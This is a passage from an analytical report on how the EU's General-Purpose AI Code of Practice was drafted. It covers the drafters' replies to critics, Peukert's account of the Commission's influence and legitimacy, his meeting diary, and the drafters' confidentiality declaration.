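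Samwald's hope that trust would speed up innovation is harder to test. Google agreed to sign the Code but still feared that it and the AI Act would slow down AI in Europe. Google mentioned a possible gain of €1.4 trillion a year by 2034 from widespread use of AI, but neither it nor Samwald offered a figure for the Code's own effect.

### Replies to Washington, the executives and Meta

Bengio responded to the US letter in May 2025 by recommending treating it as helpful suggestions, a much milder tone than his warning in February. He may have thought politeness would give Washington less to object to. Benifei had been more sceptical in March, when he told Fortune it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration, because "it would never be enough".

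The nine safety drafters published their statement only a week after the executives requested a two-year delay, but they did not mention the request in it. They asked the Commission for more staff rather than more time, which suggests they wanted it to enforce the law on schedule. Caroli and Uuk answered the executives directly that day, but neither was a drafter.

Samwald did not answer Meta directly either in his August statement, three weeks after the company refused to sign. The closest the drafters came was in February, before the refusal, when Bengio rejected some of the criticism of an earlier draft. They may have replied to Meta or the executives in interviews or on social media, but not in these formal statements.

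The drafters had little to gain from arguing publicly with Meta. The Commission was still collecting signatures, and a drafter who attacked Meta might have annoyed companies that were undecided.

### Peukert's account of the process

Peukert has described the process in more detail than the other drafters did in their joint statements. After the Code came out, he wrote an academic article about it, based on public documents and his own experience.

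He wrote that the drafters, unlike the committees that write European technical standards, had not needed consensus. They could adopt rules that some or even most participants rejected, and he said they did. He knew of no other EU instrument below the level of legislation that independent experts had drafted in this way. The AI Office and the rest of the Commission did not always welcome what the experts wrote. The nine safety drafters' complaint about the number of companies is at least one sign of such a disagreement.

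But Peukert also concluded that the July text already reflected the positions and red lines of every key actor: the drafters, the providers, the Commission and the newly established AI Board. Otherwise, he argued, the companies could not have signed and the authorities could not have approved the Code within three weeks.

These two claims are compatible because the key actors were only a small part of the thousand participants, and the drafters could overrule the rest. Peukert's account therefore supports one of the critics' main complaints, that some participants mattered much more than others.

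His evidence for the red lines is not very strong. The duties began to apply on 2 August, so the companies and the authorities all had good reason to act quickly even if they disliked parts of the text. Google signed with several objections, and xAI signed only one chapter. If Meta had a red line, the final text either crossed it or came too late to matter.

#### Who was responsible

Peukert's strongest criticism was about responsibility. Nobody voted on the Code, and no single actor controlled the drafting, the signing and the approval. A rightsholder who objects that the Code has no duty on datasets could blame the drafters, the companies or the Commission, and each could blame the others.

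He thought the code's strongest source of legitimacy was the assessment by the Commission and the AI Board. But he also called their approval a rubber stamp, because the important actors had already settled the content. If he is right, the assessment can't have added much legitimacy.

In April, while the drafters were still working, Verfassungsblog (2025) published an article that made a harsher version of this criticism, arguing that the process had no structured rules, transparency or democratic safeguards. Peukert agreed that the AI Act does not recognise the drafters' role, but he thought the support of so many different actors gave the Code fairly solid legitimacy. He quoted leading members of the European Parliament who called the result a compromise that kept "core protections". But lawmakers had also complained about last-minute removals, so Parliament's approval was less complete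 than his article suggests.

Peukert also defended the separate workshops for providers, which answers part of Nemitz and Oueslati's complaint about privileged access. But he acknowledged that everyone else could address the drafters live only in four plenary sessions, where few people got to speak.

Some of the problems he described were organisational. The AI Office had planned to appoint a chair to coordinate the whole text but never did, and the groups worked increasingly separately until they had in effect written three codes. That helped companies, which could then sign one chapter and not the others. He also blamed haste for unclear rules.

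#### The Commission's influence

Peukert's university, Goethe University, described the Commission's role in stronger terms, writing in *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* that it can "hardly be overstated". The drafters published no draft without first coordinating it with the Commission's hierarchy, which sometimes gave detailed feedback. The article gives this coordination, particularly with the Commission's copyright department, as the main reason for the two-month delay.

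The drafters described themselves as independent. They had no financial ties to the companies, but their independence was limited because they could not publish a draft without involving the institution that had appointed them. This requirement also makes it more plausible that companies or foreign governments could influence the text through senior officials, although the university does not claim that anyone did.

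Peukert helped write the Code, so his account is valuable, but he has an obvious interest in a favourable view of the process. His criticisms therefore deserve more weight than his praise. He worked on copyright and had less first-hand knowledge of the arguments over the safety chapter, where the largest AI companies had the most at stake.

### Peukert's meetings

The AI Office encouraged the drafters to meet participants individually. Peukert saw a risk of undue influence and damage to his reputation, so he published a diary of his meetings. Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries from November 2024 to June 2025, including conferences and lectures. The table shows the organisations and people listed for individual meetings after the second draft.

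| | Before the third draft | After the third draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenAI, Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Midjourney | Hugging Face, OpenAI, Alibaba |
| Rightsholders | Getty Images, the German news agency dpa | Music publishers' confederation ICMP, dpa, academic publishers' association STM |
| Industry associations | None | AI Chamber, Bitkom |
| Governments | None | Germany (twice), Italy, Finland |
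| Researchers and think tanks | European Copyright Society, Hilde Kühne, Open Future Foundation | Lisbon Council |

Peukert had at least nine meetings with AI companies and five with rightsholders. That is a clear imbalance, but rightsholders did meet him, which might surprise readers of the accounts of closed provider workshops. The number who asked for a meeting and did not get one is not public.

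Written comments on the second draft closed on 15 January 2025, and Peukert held all his listed meetings on that draft after the deadline. He spoke to OpenAI on 16 January and to Meta on 28 January, so both companies had another chance to make their case while he was rewriting the text. Meta's Kaplan publicly attacked the draft about a week after the Meta meeting, so lack of a hearing does not explain why the company went public, at least on copyright.

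In the last week of June, Peukert discussed the "final version" with the German, Italian and Finnish governments, before the closing plenary for all participants on 3 July. Some governments therefore had an early opportunity to comment, though the list does not show whether they had the full text.

At about the same time, Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the code. Peukert's list contains no meeting with a named company about the final version, but it covers only his own meetings. The Commission was holding separate talks with companies that month, so the allegation may still be true.

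The list names no US official. It also describes the subject of each meeting in only a few words, such as "Discussed 3rd draft", so it doesn't show what a company asked for or whether Peukert agreed.

### The confidentiality declaration

According to Peukert, all the drafters had to sign a confidentiality declaration that binds them until 10 July 2030, five years after publication, unless the AI Office approves an earlier release in writing.

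Some confidentiality is reasonable, because companies may tell drafters more about their models if they trust the drafters to keep it private, and drafters may argue more freely if nobody will quote them later. But the declaration is hard to reconcile with the third draft's promise to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible".

The drafters can still explain and praise the Code, as they have done, but they presumably cannot reveal who asked them to delete a measure, what officials advised, or which of them disagreed. An outsider would need those facts to distinguish pressure from persuasion. A drafter who wanted to disclose pressure from the Commission would need permission from the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

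The nine safety drafters may have left their "difficult trade-offs" unexplained because they had something to hide, were being tactful, or had promised not to discuss them, so their silence is poor evidence either way.

The declaration may outlast the current text of the Code. Peukert expects a review at least every two years, so the AI Office could revise the Code twice before its drafters are free to explain how they wrote it.
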